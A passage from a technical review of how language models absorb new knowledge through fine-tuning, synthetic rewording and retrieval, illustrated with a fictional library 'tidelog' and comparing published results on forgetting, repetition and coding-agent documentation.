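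The losses have three main explanations. The model may run out of capacity and overwrite old facts. It may learn to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant fact, which was the explanation Gekhman and colleagues favoured in 2024. Or new facts may interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

To test these, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The number of facts, the questions and the training were the same, and the smallest Qwen model learned every new fact in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million places with name-like labels, compared with about 4 points for a million with random labels.

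Limited capacity can't explain this difference, since both sets contained the same amount to learn, and a million pairs of place and country contain less than 10 million bits, far below what a model of this size can store. The result is also hard to reconcile with the habit explanation, because training on either set rewarded the model equally for answering.

The team then made labels that resembled real names to different degrees. Training on 10,000 of them lowered accuracy on real places by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 or 10.3 points, with larger drops for labels that were more similar to real cities inside the untrained model.

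Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a simple memory that stores each answer under a key, which is the model's internal representation of the subject. Learning a new fact changes the memory for every key that overlaps with the new one. If Bergadena is in Greece, then Milan, which has a similar key, moves slightly towards Greece as well. Over many new facts, the chance of losing an old one depends on

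$$\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{M\,\overline{\rho^2}\,/\,d}},$$

where $m$ is how far the correct answer leads the next-best one, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M$ is the number of new facts, $\overline{\rho^2}$ is their average squared overlap with the old fact, and $d$ is the size of the keys. The smaller this ratio, the more likely the model is to forget. Doubling the overlap does as much harm as quadrupling the number of facts. The formula simplifies a real model a great deal, and the team uses it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

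Interference probably explains only part of the harm. In the 2024 experiment, learning unknown facts also hurt answers to kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, training on where places are hurt answers about who founded an organisation. This effect was a little over a third as large as the effect on questions similar to the training ones. In the rank-1 experiment, the model also stopped refusing to answer, which a habit of always answering would explain well.

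If code works the same way, training on `tidelog` would do the most harm to the model's knowledge of similar libraries. For example, the data library pandas also has a `resample` method, but with different arguments, so a model that learned the `tidelog` version might start using `every` in pandas. A large framework would have more such overlaps. However, Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of old facts, and their models learned all the new ones. This kind of interference could lower scores in KOCO-BENCH by damaging general programming knowledge, but nobody has tested whether it did.

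### Protecting old knowledge during training

The formula implies that a lower learning rate should reduce forgetting, and the work by Lin and colleagues described earlier found that the reduction can be large. A lower rate also slows the learning of new facts, so learning rates should be compared by how much a model has forgotten by the time it has learned those facts.

Kaplan and colleagues made that comparison for several methods. The most effective was self-distillation, in which a model learns from the probabilities of another copy of itself. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever its probabilities moved away from those of the copy. The results for the smallest Qwen model were (percent correct):

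| Method | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 81.4 | about 95 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Training only the attention matrices | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary SFT on known facts only | 95.8 | – |

EWC (elastic weight consolidation) discourages changes to weights that seem important for old knowledge. Like LoRA, it recovered only about 5 points, while self-distillation recovered nearly 13 and lost about 1 point on the new facts. Training only the attention matrices preserved old knowledge because the model learned almost nothing new. A company that trained only those matrices could find no damage on general tests and wrongly conclude that the method was safe.

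Self-distillation also helped with ordinary instruction data. The team trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the peak with SFT and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. However, SFT left the model only 2.6 points less accurate than before training, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions. Such data contains fewer new facts than a framework's manual would, so self-distillation may matter more for frameworks.

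Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, used a different version in which the teacher supplies the new knowledge. The teacher is the original model with a document in its prompt. The student is the same model with a LoRA adapter and no document. Both read the same question and answer, and training brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. At each position in the answer, the quantity to reduce is

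$$\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{p_{\text{student}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens.

Suppose the document is the manual page for `resample`. The teacher might give `every` a probability of 97% and the student 5%, so training changes the student a lot there. At the next bracket or comma, their probabilities are already similar, so training changes the student very little. SFT would push the probability of every token in the answer towards 100%, even where other wordings were just as good. Kujanpää and colleagues argue that these unnecessary changes increase forgetting.

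They tested the method on questions about Wikipedia passages, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, with a separate adapter for each source. The table gives averages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct over the four sources, and its score on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as a measure of forgetting (percent correct):

| | New knowledge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.6 | 38.3 |
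| Original model with retrieval | 89.2 | – |
| Continued pre-training | 46.5 | – |
| SFT | 80.7 | 31.9 |
| Distillation | 88.4 | 34.0 |
| Distillation with general data | 87.8 | 37.2 |
| Distillation with general data and more questions | 90.5 | 37.9 |

Distillation nearly matched retrieval, even with no document in the prompt. It caused less forgetting than SFT but still lost 4.3 of the original 38.3 points. Mixing in general instructions from the Tülu 3 dataset recovered most of that loss. The training encouraged the student to keep the original model's probabilities on these instructions. The team did not report MMLU-Pro scores for SFT with the same general data, so the mixing may have done more than the distillation to limit forgetting.

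In the last row, training on more questions about the same documents improved the model's new knowledge without increasing forgetting. So a larger training set doesn't necessarily do more harm, at least when the extra questions cover the same material and the training includes general data.

Neither study tested code, where the second method has a weakness because the student can learn only what the teacher can do with the document. Llama-3.1-8B failed most of the numba-cuda tasks even with oracle context, so as a teacher it would pass on many wrong calls. Running the teacher's programs and distilling only from those that pass their tests, as PriCoder does for SFT, might avoid many of these errors.

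### Restoring lost skills afterwards

Another approach accepts some damage and repairs it later. In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* described a test with Qwen3-8B and the company's own internal documents. The company measured what the model knew about the documents and how well it followed instructions on IFEval, a benchmark that checks requirements such as the format of an answer (percent):

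| | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, followed by distillation | 41 | 83 |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's knowledge but nearly halved its ability to follow instructions. Mixing in chat data, which paired general requests from Tülu 3 with answers written by the original Qwen3-8B, prevented most of the damage when it made up at least 30% of the training data. No mixture prevented all of it, and the model learned less about the company as the share of chat data grew. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training restored some of the lost ability, but never all of it. The model learned less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and LoRA still caused forgetting.

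Thinking Machines found that Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions even when it was trained on answers it had generated itself. This probably happened because each small batch of answers differs by chance from what the model would write on average. Each update therefore moves the model slightly away from its starting point, and nothing in SFT pulls it back.

On-policy distillation avoids this by using the original model as a fixed reference. The trained model answers general chat requests in its own words, and the original model computes a probability for each token of the answer. Each token then earns a reward of

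$$\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{trained}},$$

so training makes a token less likely if the original model would have been less inclined to write it. None of these requests concern the company's documents.

This step restored most of the instruction-following ability and raised the knowledge score from 36% to 41%. The step included no documents, so the model had presumably already learned some of the answers but failed to give them. The same could be true of the KOCO-BENCH models, which trained on raw files and may have learned more about their frameworks than their code showed. Running the same repair step on them and repeating the tests would check this with little effort.

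The evidence for this method is still limited. The test used one model and one private set of documents and did not compare the method with retrieval. Thinking Machines also sells a training service that supports the technique. Other developers face the same problem of preserving a model's earlier abilities, on a larger scale. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that the developers of the language model GLM-5 had to do this from one stage of reinforcement learning to the next.

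## Rewording a small corpus helps, repeating it can backfire

More training text helped with ndonnx but was associated with lower scores in KOCO-BENCH, perhaps partly because the kind of extra text differed between the two. In studies of small corpora, rewording the facts brought large gains, while repeating them word for word brought small gains or losses. Adding documents on other topics lowered recall unless the researchers also changed the training settings.

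### Facts a model can recite but not use

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model can use what it has memorised. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-style models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

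| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but could not answer questions about it. It did best on birth dates, with 33% correct, because the date always came straight after the name. More repetition did not help. A model over five times as large still failed after 1,350 passes over the same biographies.

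To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in the text. With one biography per person, the classifier could predict only about 2% of employers until the text had almost reached the employer's name. With five shuffled wordings, it could predict nearly all of them as soon as the person's name had appeared. The first model had apparently learned to link the employer to the combination of birth date, university and subject, so a question that contained only the person's name didn't include the details it needed to recall the employer.

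The timing of the questions mattered too. When the training text included questions about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the others, even with only one biography per person. These models were trained only on the biographies and questions about them, so the effect is probably weaker in a model already trained on much of the web. But Ovadia and colleagues found that Llama 2, Mistral and Orca 2, which had such training, also learned more with each added rewording.

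### Learning a form of request separately from a fact

A failure like this could mean that the model learned the fact poorly, or that it learned the fact but can't produce it for a certain kind of request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated these two possibilities by training in two stages. First, one copy of a model trained on 1,000 invented countries and their capitals only in plain statements, while another copy trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then trained on 1,000 new capitals, all in statements of the form "The capital of X is Y."

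The table shows how often Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, then produced the new capitals (percent):

| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

Both copies had the same training on the new capitals, so the difference must come from the first stage. The first copy still scored zero on the list form (third row of the table) after training four times as long on the new capitals. It had stored the answers, though, because its accuracy on the list form rose to 96.3% when the team replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from a request that worked.

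The first stage still helped when its facts were false or weren't about capitals. Accuracy on the list form was 64% with wrong capitals and 90% with currencies. But the benefit was small for requests that shared little wording with the practised forms, as the last two rows show.

The model answered 38% of the list requests when 5% of the new facts also appeared in other request forms, but only 0.3% when the added text was paraphrased statements instead. This suggests that, for `tidelog`, a few lines of code that use the `every` argument may help the model write code more than five differently worded descriptions of it.

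The result may be weaker for the models programmers use. The experiments covered models up to 1.5 billion parameters. The statement-only version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered 60% of the list requests, probably because it had seen more text in that form before. Jang and colleagues expect larger models and instruction tuning to change the size of the effect.

### Turning 1.3 million tokens into 455 million

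A company with one manual has few rewordings of anything in it, so it would have to produce them. The best-known method is EntiGraph, which Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tested on 265 articles and short books from QuALITY. It has three steps:

1. A language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, reads a document and lists its main entities, such as people, places and concepts.
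2. For pairs and groups of three entities, the same model writes a text about how they relate in that document.
3. The model that is to learn the material trains on all these texts by continued pre-training, mixed with some general web text to limit forgetting.

In the `tidelog` manual, the entities might include `resample` and missing readings. A text about the two could explain that `resample` will include the -999s that mark missing readings in its averages unless the user blanks them first. The manual never states those facts together.

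From 1.3 million tokens of source text, EntiGraph produced 455 million, about 350 times as many. Llama 3 8B trained on them for two passes and then answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%:

| | Without documents | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Trained on EntiGraph texts | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training gave 80% of the gain from retrieval, and combining the two worked slightly better than retrieval alone. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens gave a score below 39.5%, even after the team tuned the number of passes and the share of general text. Plain rephrasing helped, but the gains slowed early, and the team stopped at 38 million tokens. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, so Llama can't have got all of its gain from GPT-4's knowledge of them.

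Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a source states some relations between entities and implies others. If it links A to B and B to C, a synthetic text can state the link between A and C. After $t$ such texts, the share of all relations that the model knows is about

$$p + C\Bigl(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Bigr),$$

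where $p$ is the share that the source states outright and $C$ is the further share that follows from it. The relations fall into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the size of group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that a new text covers a given relation in it. Common relations turn up early and rare ones late, so learning is fast at first, then slows, then stops at $p + C$. Rewording can't add anything that the source does not imply. If the `tidelog` manual never mentioned the -999 rule, no number of synthetic texts would reliably supply it.

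### Inferences that training misses

A more controlled experiment shows why it helps to write out these implications. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information in its prompt and through fine-tuning. In one test, the training text gave each celebrity's name and then a description, and the model had to pick the right name for a description. It got almost none right after fine-tuning, but nearly all of them right with the whole training set in its prompt.

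The team then had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence and draw conclusions from several documents at once. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these additions worked about as well as the prompt. The results were similar for simple logical deductions.

The gap was smaller in a test where the facts formed a connected system. The team replaced the words in a real hierarchy of animals and objects with nonsense words and wrote 2,200 short documents about it. Fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals, perhaps because other statements in the text supported them. Questions about a category stayed hard with either method when the text gave only one fact about it.

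By the same logic, a model trained on the page for `resample` may complete a call to it but fail to identify which function takes the argument `every`. With the page in the prompt, the model can do both equally easily. However, Lampinen and colleagues put all or much of the training set in the prompt, so their results don't account for search errors.

### Which rewordings help most

Later studies compared ways of writing the synthetic text. In *Active Reading*, the method of Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, a model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as drawing a timeline or inventing quiz questions, and then applies each one. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia pages and asked 3,449 questions about obscure facts in them. Each method of rewriting produced about 4 billion words:

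| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| None, with the right pages in the prompt | 65.9% |

Variety seems to explain the ranking better than coverage does. Each method's text contained the answers to most of a sample of 100 questions, and the question-and-answer text contained the most. Active Reading's texts differed more from one another, while paraphrases of the same page soon became alike.

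Active Reading matched the original model with documents in the prompt, but that was a weak baseline. The original model had no instruction tuning and used the pages poorly, whereas an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 90.6% with them. The original model had also probably seen the Wikipedia pages in training, so some of the gain from Active Reading may come from strengthening facts it had half learned. On financial reports, Active Reading scored at most 26.8%, compared with 44.4% for the original model with the right documents.

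In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) returned to QuALITY and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on up to 700 million synthetic tokens. With paraphrases, EntiGraph, Active Reading, and questions with explained answers, accuracy levelled off below the roughly 65% achieved with retrieval. With an equal mixture of questions and Active Reading documents, accuracy kept improving and reached 67.0%. Focusing each document on a particular question slightly increased the lead over retrieval.

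The questions probably taught the model both the facts and how to recall them. Mixing questions about medical records with documents about the QuALITY stories worked better than the documents alone, though questions about the stories worked best. Jang and colleagues likewise found that practice with one set of facts helps a model retrieve others. Larger models also needed less text. According to the fitted curves, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would match retrieval after training on 102 times as many tokens as the source contained, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version would need 813 times as many.

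A simple rewriting method can be enough. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts, including ones that ask for a case study or a teacher's explanation. With the same number of tokens, it matched or beat EntiGraph and Active Reading. On questions about 200 Wikipedia passages, raising the number of rewrites per passage from 5 to 27 increased the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 58.2% to 70.7%. Systems that use reinforcement learning to learn which rewrites work best did well with little text, but their output became less varied as the corpus grew.

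### Repeating the same text

Repetition often helps a little before it does harm. Repeating the Wikipedia pages roughly doubled Llama's score, while repeating the QuALITY articles lowered it. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) tracked the harm during continued pre-training with LoRA on documents about the invented companies from *Knowledge-Instruct*. The loss on held-out questions reached its lowest point within seven passes and then rose sharply, so the model was getting worse at answering questions about the documents even as it got better at predicting their text.

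Their remedy is to change the text slightly on every pass. A program replaces a random share of the input tokens, with 15 to 30% working best, but leaves the tokens to predict as they were. The quantity to reduce becomes

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid \tilde{w}_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_{t-1}),$$

where $\tilde{w}$ marks the partly altered text. If the manual says "set every to the length of the interval", the model might have to predict "interval" after "set every to the purple of the". It can't rely on one exact string of words, because that string keeps changing. It also never trains to write "purple", since the altered words appear only in the input.

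Two of the four test corpora were IBM technical manuals, one of them about automating storage systems through APIs and scripts. The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct were (percent correct, as judged by a language model):

| | Storage manual | OpenShift manual | Invented companies | Obscure Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.6 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Ordinary training | 29.7 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
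| Training with random replacements | 43.5 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 20.2 |

On the invented companies, a version that replaced tokens with a mask symbol scored higher than ordinary training on nine times as much text, including paraphrases. Combining masks with paraphrases worked even better. These scores are still far below those for SFT in *Knowledge-Instruct*, though the model and scoring there were different. The manuals are the closest of these corpora to software documentation, but the models were tested on answering questions, not on writing working code.

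### From 10 to 10,000 insertions

The most extreme test of repetition comes from pre-training. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 28,108 facts from the database Wikidata, such as the material of an object or the capital of a region. They removed passages mentioning these facts from 58 billion tokens of educational web pages, then inserted each fact between 10 and 10,000 times as a fixed sentence, such as "The capital of X is Y". They trained models of 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on the resulting text.

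Recall rose with the number of insertions up to a point and then fell, eventually below the score of a model that had never seen the sentences. Larger models recalled more at any given number of insertions, but their scores peaked at lower numbers. The team fitted each model's results with

$$P(F) = a\,F^{b}\,e^{-cF},$$

where $F$ is the number of insertions and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The factor $F^b$ stands for the benefit of repetition and $e^{-cF}$ for its harm. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $F = b/c$. To predict the peak for a larger model, they used

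$$F(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation in training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $E$ are constants.

The second formula in this "knowledge infusion scaling law" can hold only for a fixed amount of training text, and researchers would have to fit it again for each amount. It predicts a lower peak with more computation, but training on 75 or 100 billion tokens, which takes more computation, moved the peak to higher numbers of insertions. The first formula also gives zero recall at zero insertions, although guessing among the four answer options gives about 25%.

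It is also unclear whether the models forgot the facts. They were trained on statements, but the test compared the probabilities of four answers to a question. Jang and colleagues showed that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked in another form. Training on ten thousand copies of one sentence might tie the fact so closely to that sentence that the question no longer elicits it. Checking whether the models can complete the original sentence from its beginning would help distinguish this from real forgetting.

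Lv and colleagues found less benefit from varied wording than the other studies did. Ten templates used ten times each beat one template used 100 times only in the smallest models, and using 100 different templates also made little difference. Their multiple-choice test may hide a benefit, because choosing an answer is easier than producing one. They ran this comparison with 100 insertions, so it doesn't show whether varied wording would prevent the fall at higher numbers of insertions.

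Fine-tuning on documentation resembles this experiment only loosely. It starts from a model already trained on English and Python, its text is far more varied than six kinds of template sentence, and it usually takes a handful of passes. The number of repetitions that does harm also differs, since ordinary training in the KItCAT experiment began to overfit after about seven passes, fewer than the smallest number of insertions that Lv and colleagues tried. Their results are a reason to expect that too much repetition can do harm, but a company can't use them to decide how many passes to make over a manual.

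### Adding other documents

The Active Reading study comes closest to testing whether a larger corpus lowers recall. Lin and colleagues first trained on the pages needed for the test questions, then added rewritten text from other Wikipedia pages to make the collection 4 and then 16 times as large. Every model trained on the necessary pages and answered the same questions, but recall fell substantially with the larger collections. Harder questions could explain the trend in KOCO-BENCH, but they can't explain this drop. Recall may still have fallen because each necessary page made up a smaller share of the training.

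The loss was reversible. The team raised the learning rate thirtyfold and mixed in much more general web text. They kept training on the necessary pages at 5,000 steps while increasing the total to 200,000, so the share of those pages fell from 80% to 2.5%. As the total grew, recall dropped at first but returned to its original level in the largest runs. The team credits the general text, but other Wikipedia text increased at the same time, so the experiment does not prove which caused the recovery.

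The errors in the middle of this range suggest interference. When one model was asked who received a certain award in 2010, it answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year according to the same page. A model that had lost its general abilities would be more likely to give a badly formed or unrelated answer.

This is the best evidence so far that a larger corpus can hinder learning. It also suggests that the harm depends on how the model is trained, so KOCO-BENCH's uniform training settings may explain part of its trend.

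### What a framework's files add

None of these studies varied the files in a code repository, so applying their results to frameworks is an inference. When a repository grows, the added text is usually not the kind of rewording that helped here. The changelog of `tidelog` might describe hundreds of old bug fixes and mention `every` once, in a line saying that it replaced `freq`. Generated files may copy the same signature many times, which is more like extra training passes over the same text than a new explanation. After all these additions, the -999 rule would still appear only once.

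Tests are a partial exception, because they contain real calls. A test that resamples a log shows `every="10min"` in working code, which is the form a programmer needs. But many tests exercise internal helpers or deliberately pass wrong arguments, so a model trained on the raw files has to learn which calls to imitate.

If this reasoning is right, a company should remove the duplicates and most of the changelog, then spend the training time on varied explanations, requests and programs for the functions that users call. Training on synthesised programs for ndonnx roughly followed this approach. An average KOCO-BENCH corpus has 77,000 lines, or perhaps 770,000 tokens, so rewriting it on the scale of EntiGraph would mean generating about 270 million tokens, which is manageable. Generated explanations can contain errors. Yang and colleagues found none in the sample they checked, but they had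 GPT-4 Turbo write about stories and articles, where errors are easier to notice than a wrong default value in a function call.

The company may not have to rewrite the whole manual. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about people with only one biography. *DKL* reports a similar effect with a technical manual, where adding questions about chapters 1 to 3 to the training text improved answers about chapters 4 and 5. In both cases, the model had also trained on the material that was not reworded. That may be why training on numba-cuda did not improve answers about ndonnx, whose documentation the model had never seen. Varied examples for the most used `tidelog` functions might therefore help with the others, as long as the training text includes the rest of the manual.

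## What happens to retrieval when the corpus grows

In the Active Reading experiment, training on extra documents could lower a model's recall of the pages it needed. Retrieval can't cause this loss because it doesn't change the model's weights. But a larger index may make the right page harder to find, and if the program puts more passages in the prompt to compensate, the model has more irrelevant text to ignore.

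### A larger index

Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, enlarged the index while keeping the number of passages in the prompt the same. They divided 264 million English web pages into twelve equal parts and searched one part, then two, and so on up to all twelve. An embedding search picked ten pages, a second embedding model ranked the chunks of those pages, and the best eight went into the prompt. The test models were five sizes of Qwen3. On 1,769 real Google queries, they gave exactly the expected answer this often (percent):

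| Pages in the index | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 16.7 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 32.5 |
| 44 million | 19.5 | 28.3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| 110 million | 22.8 | 30.2 | 34.4 | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| 264 million | 25.1 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, doubling the index helped more than switching to the 8-billion-parameter model. Once the index reached about five times its original size, the gain from adding each further part was too small to distinguish from chance. The extra search added almost no computation, because searching one part takes, by the team's estimate, less than a hundred-thousandth of what even the smallest model needs to write an answer.

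The larger index helped because more questions had a passage containing the answer among the eight chunks. The models used these passages about equally well at every index size, which Ning and colleagues measured by dividing the share of questions that retrieval newly solved by the share with an answer in the prompt.

This helps a search engine, but a framework's documentation grows differently. Many web pages state which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst", so each new part of the index is another chance to find one. The `tidelog` page on `resample` is in the index from the start, and adding pages about 3,999 other functions only increases the chance of retrieving the wrong one. Ning and colleagues advise caution about applying their results to private company documents.

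The evidence on software is weaker. Retrieval scores in KOCO-BENCH did not fall as corpora grew, but they came from only five frameworks.

### Pages that one vector cannot bring together

Many requests need two pages that have little in common, such as the one on `resample` and the one with the -999 rule. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed that an embedding search cannot return every combination of pages if its vectors are too short.

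Suppose each vector has only two numbers and a length of 1, so that every page is a point on a circle. The `tidelog` manual has four pages, which lie around the circle in the order resampling, plotting, missing readings and loading files. The query is also a point on the circle, and the search returns the two nearest pages, which are always neighbours. A query can return resampling with plotting or with loading files, but no query can return it with missing readings, because those two pages are on opposite sides. Adding a third number to each vector solves the problem, because four points on a sphere can all be equally far apart, and a query halfway between any two of them is closest to those two.

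In general, if a search must be able to return any $k$ of $n$ documents, the vectors need at least

$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

numbers, where $2\gamma$ is the required gap in score between the documents that belong in the result and those that do not. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value Weller and colleagues consider typical, returning any five of 4,000 pages takes at least 16 numbers. The embedding models they tested have 1,024 to 4,096, so this limit should not trouble a framework's manual.

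Real embedding models fail at corpus sizes far below the formula's limit. The team wrote short documents listing what invented people like and asked questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right documents. With 50,000 documents, the embedding models found less than 20% of the right ones in their top 100 results. Even with only 46 documents, the best model found less than 60% of the right ones in its top two results. Training an embedding model on similar questions hardly helped.

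BM25 came close to a perfect score because the question repeats a word from the document. Replacing those words with synonyms in the small collection lowered BM25's score by 89% and one embedding model's by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly with all 46 documents in its prompt.

The test was deliberately hard, because its questions together required almost every possible pair of documents. Programmers more often need pages on related topics. Still, the test is a reason to combine BM25 with embeddings and to let a language model choose from a longer list of results. For code, BM25 may be the better starting point. *MatClaw* (2026), an agent for materials science, answered most accurately when it used BM25 on chunks that follow the structure of the source code.

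### More passages in the prompt

Returning ten passages instead of five makes it more likely that the page with the -999 rule is among them. It also adds text the model doesn't need. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When More Retrieval Hurts*, measured the effect on code review, in which a model comments on a piece of code. They retrieved past reviews of similar code and put one, three or five in the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows BLEU scores on two collections of real reviews:

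| Reviews in the prompt | Nine languages | Java only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | 5.12 |
| Random | 11.29 | 10.88 |
| Best match | 12.32 | 12.96 |
| Best three | 11.76 | 11.74 |
| Best five | 10.81 | 10.80 |

On both collections, using five retrieved reviews gave slightly worse results than a random choice. Meng and colleagues suggest that several reviews give the model conflicting guidance on what to criticise. The prompt included the reviews but not the code they were about, so it contained little to indicate which review applied.

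The random reviews achieved 84% of the best gain on the first collection and 73% on the second. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the model what a review looks like, and one example is enough for that. But a program that calls five new functions may need five documentation pages. The study shows that extra passages can hurt, but it doesn't establish how many passages a programmer should retrieve.

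Extra passages probably do the most harm when they look relevant. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added misleading or useless text to questions for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The more the added text resembled the question, the less accurate the models were and the longer they reasoned. Making the added text longer did not lengthen their reasoning, so the paper concludes that the models treated similar text as useful information.

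A larger framework could make retrieval worse even if the number of passages stays at five. If `tidelog` has one function for averaging readings, the other four passages will be about something else, and the model can easily ignore them. If it has twenty such functions, all five passages may look right. This would also fit the loss that NovelAPIBench found even when the search had returned the right function.

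### Agents that look things up

A coding agent can search again when its first search fails, which probably helped Claude Code reach 34.2% on KOCO-BENCH, but the agent still has to open the documentation to benefit from it.

*AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, published by Vercel in January 2026, describes a test of this on Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites. The tasks used functions from version 16, which was too new to be in the models' training data. Vercel supplied the documentation in two ways. The first was a skill, a package of instructions and documents that an agent can choose to open. The second was AGENTS.md, a file in the project folder that is always included in the agent's prompt. It held an 8-kilobyte index of where to find each page of the documentation.

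The agent passed 53% of the tasks without documentation. The rate was the same with the skill, because the agent never opened it in 56% of cases. When Vercel added an instruction to use the skill, the pass rate rose to 79%, and with the index it reached 100%. The published percentages all fit a test of 19 tasks, so the difference between 79% and 100% would be four tasks. The index came with an instruction to rely on the documentation rather than on memory, and the test did not separate their effects.

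Google reported a much larger benefit from a skill, again in a test of its own product. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) used 117 requests for code that calls Google's Gemini models. The skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 28.2% to 96.6%. But an answer counted as a failure if it used one of Google's outdated libraries, so the test mainly measured whether the model chose the right library. One sentence naming the new library might have achieved much of the gain.

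Independent research has been less favourable to instruction files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the instructions in these files and tested their code more thoroughly, but did not solve significantly more tasks. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) suggests why. It found that short descriptions of the code did not help agents that could read the code itself, and concluded that such documentation is useful only when the source is unavailable.

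That conclusion is too strong for knowledge that isn't in the source code. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) asked 100 questions that required the documentation of well-known Python libraries. On a scale from 0 to 1, four models scored 0.05 to 0.09 higher with documentation and code than with code alone. Similarly, an agent reading the source of `resample` would see that it doesn't check for -999, but might not realise that tide gauges use this number for missing readings.

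Documentation can also change how an agent writes code without making the code work more often. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a test published by the Rails project, ran eight models on 21 tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. Each task had a ready-made solution in Rails, but the models mostly wrote their own. Even Claude Fable 5 used the Rails function in only 35% of its runs. When GPT-5.6 Luna received guides and API documentation, it used Rails functions more often, but its success rate hardly changed. More reasoning raised that rate from 73% to 89%. Rails is an old framework covered in every model's training data, so missing knowledge was probably not the main obstacle.

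### Public frameworks and a private language

Newer models need much less help with Next.js. The Next.js *AI Agent Evaluations* lists results for current and older models, each run in a coding agent. A model passes a task if any of four attempts succeeds.

| Model | Without documentation | With documentation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (run in April 2026) | 36% | 64% | $0.12 |
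| Claude Opus 4.8 (run in May 2026) | 68% | 75% | $0.29 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% | 96% | $0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% | $0.84 |
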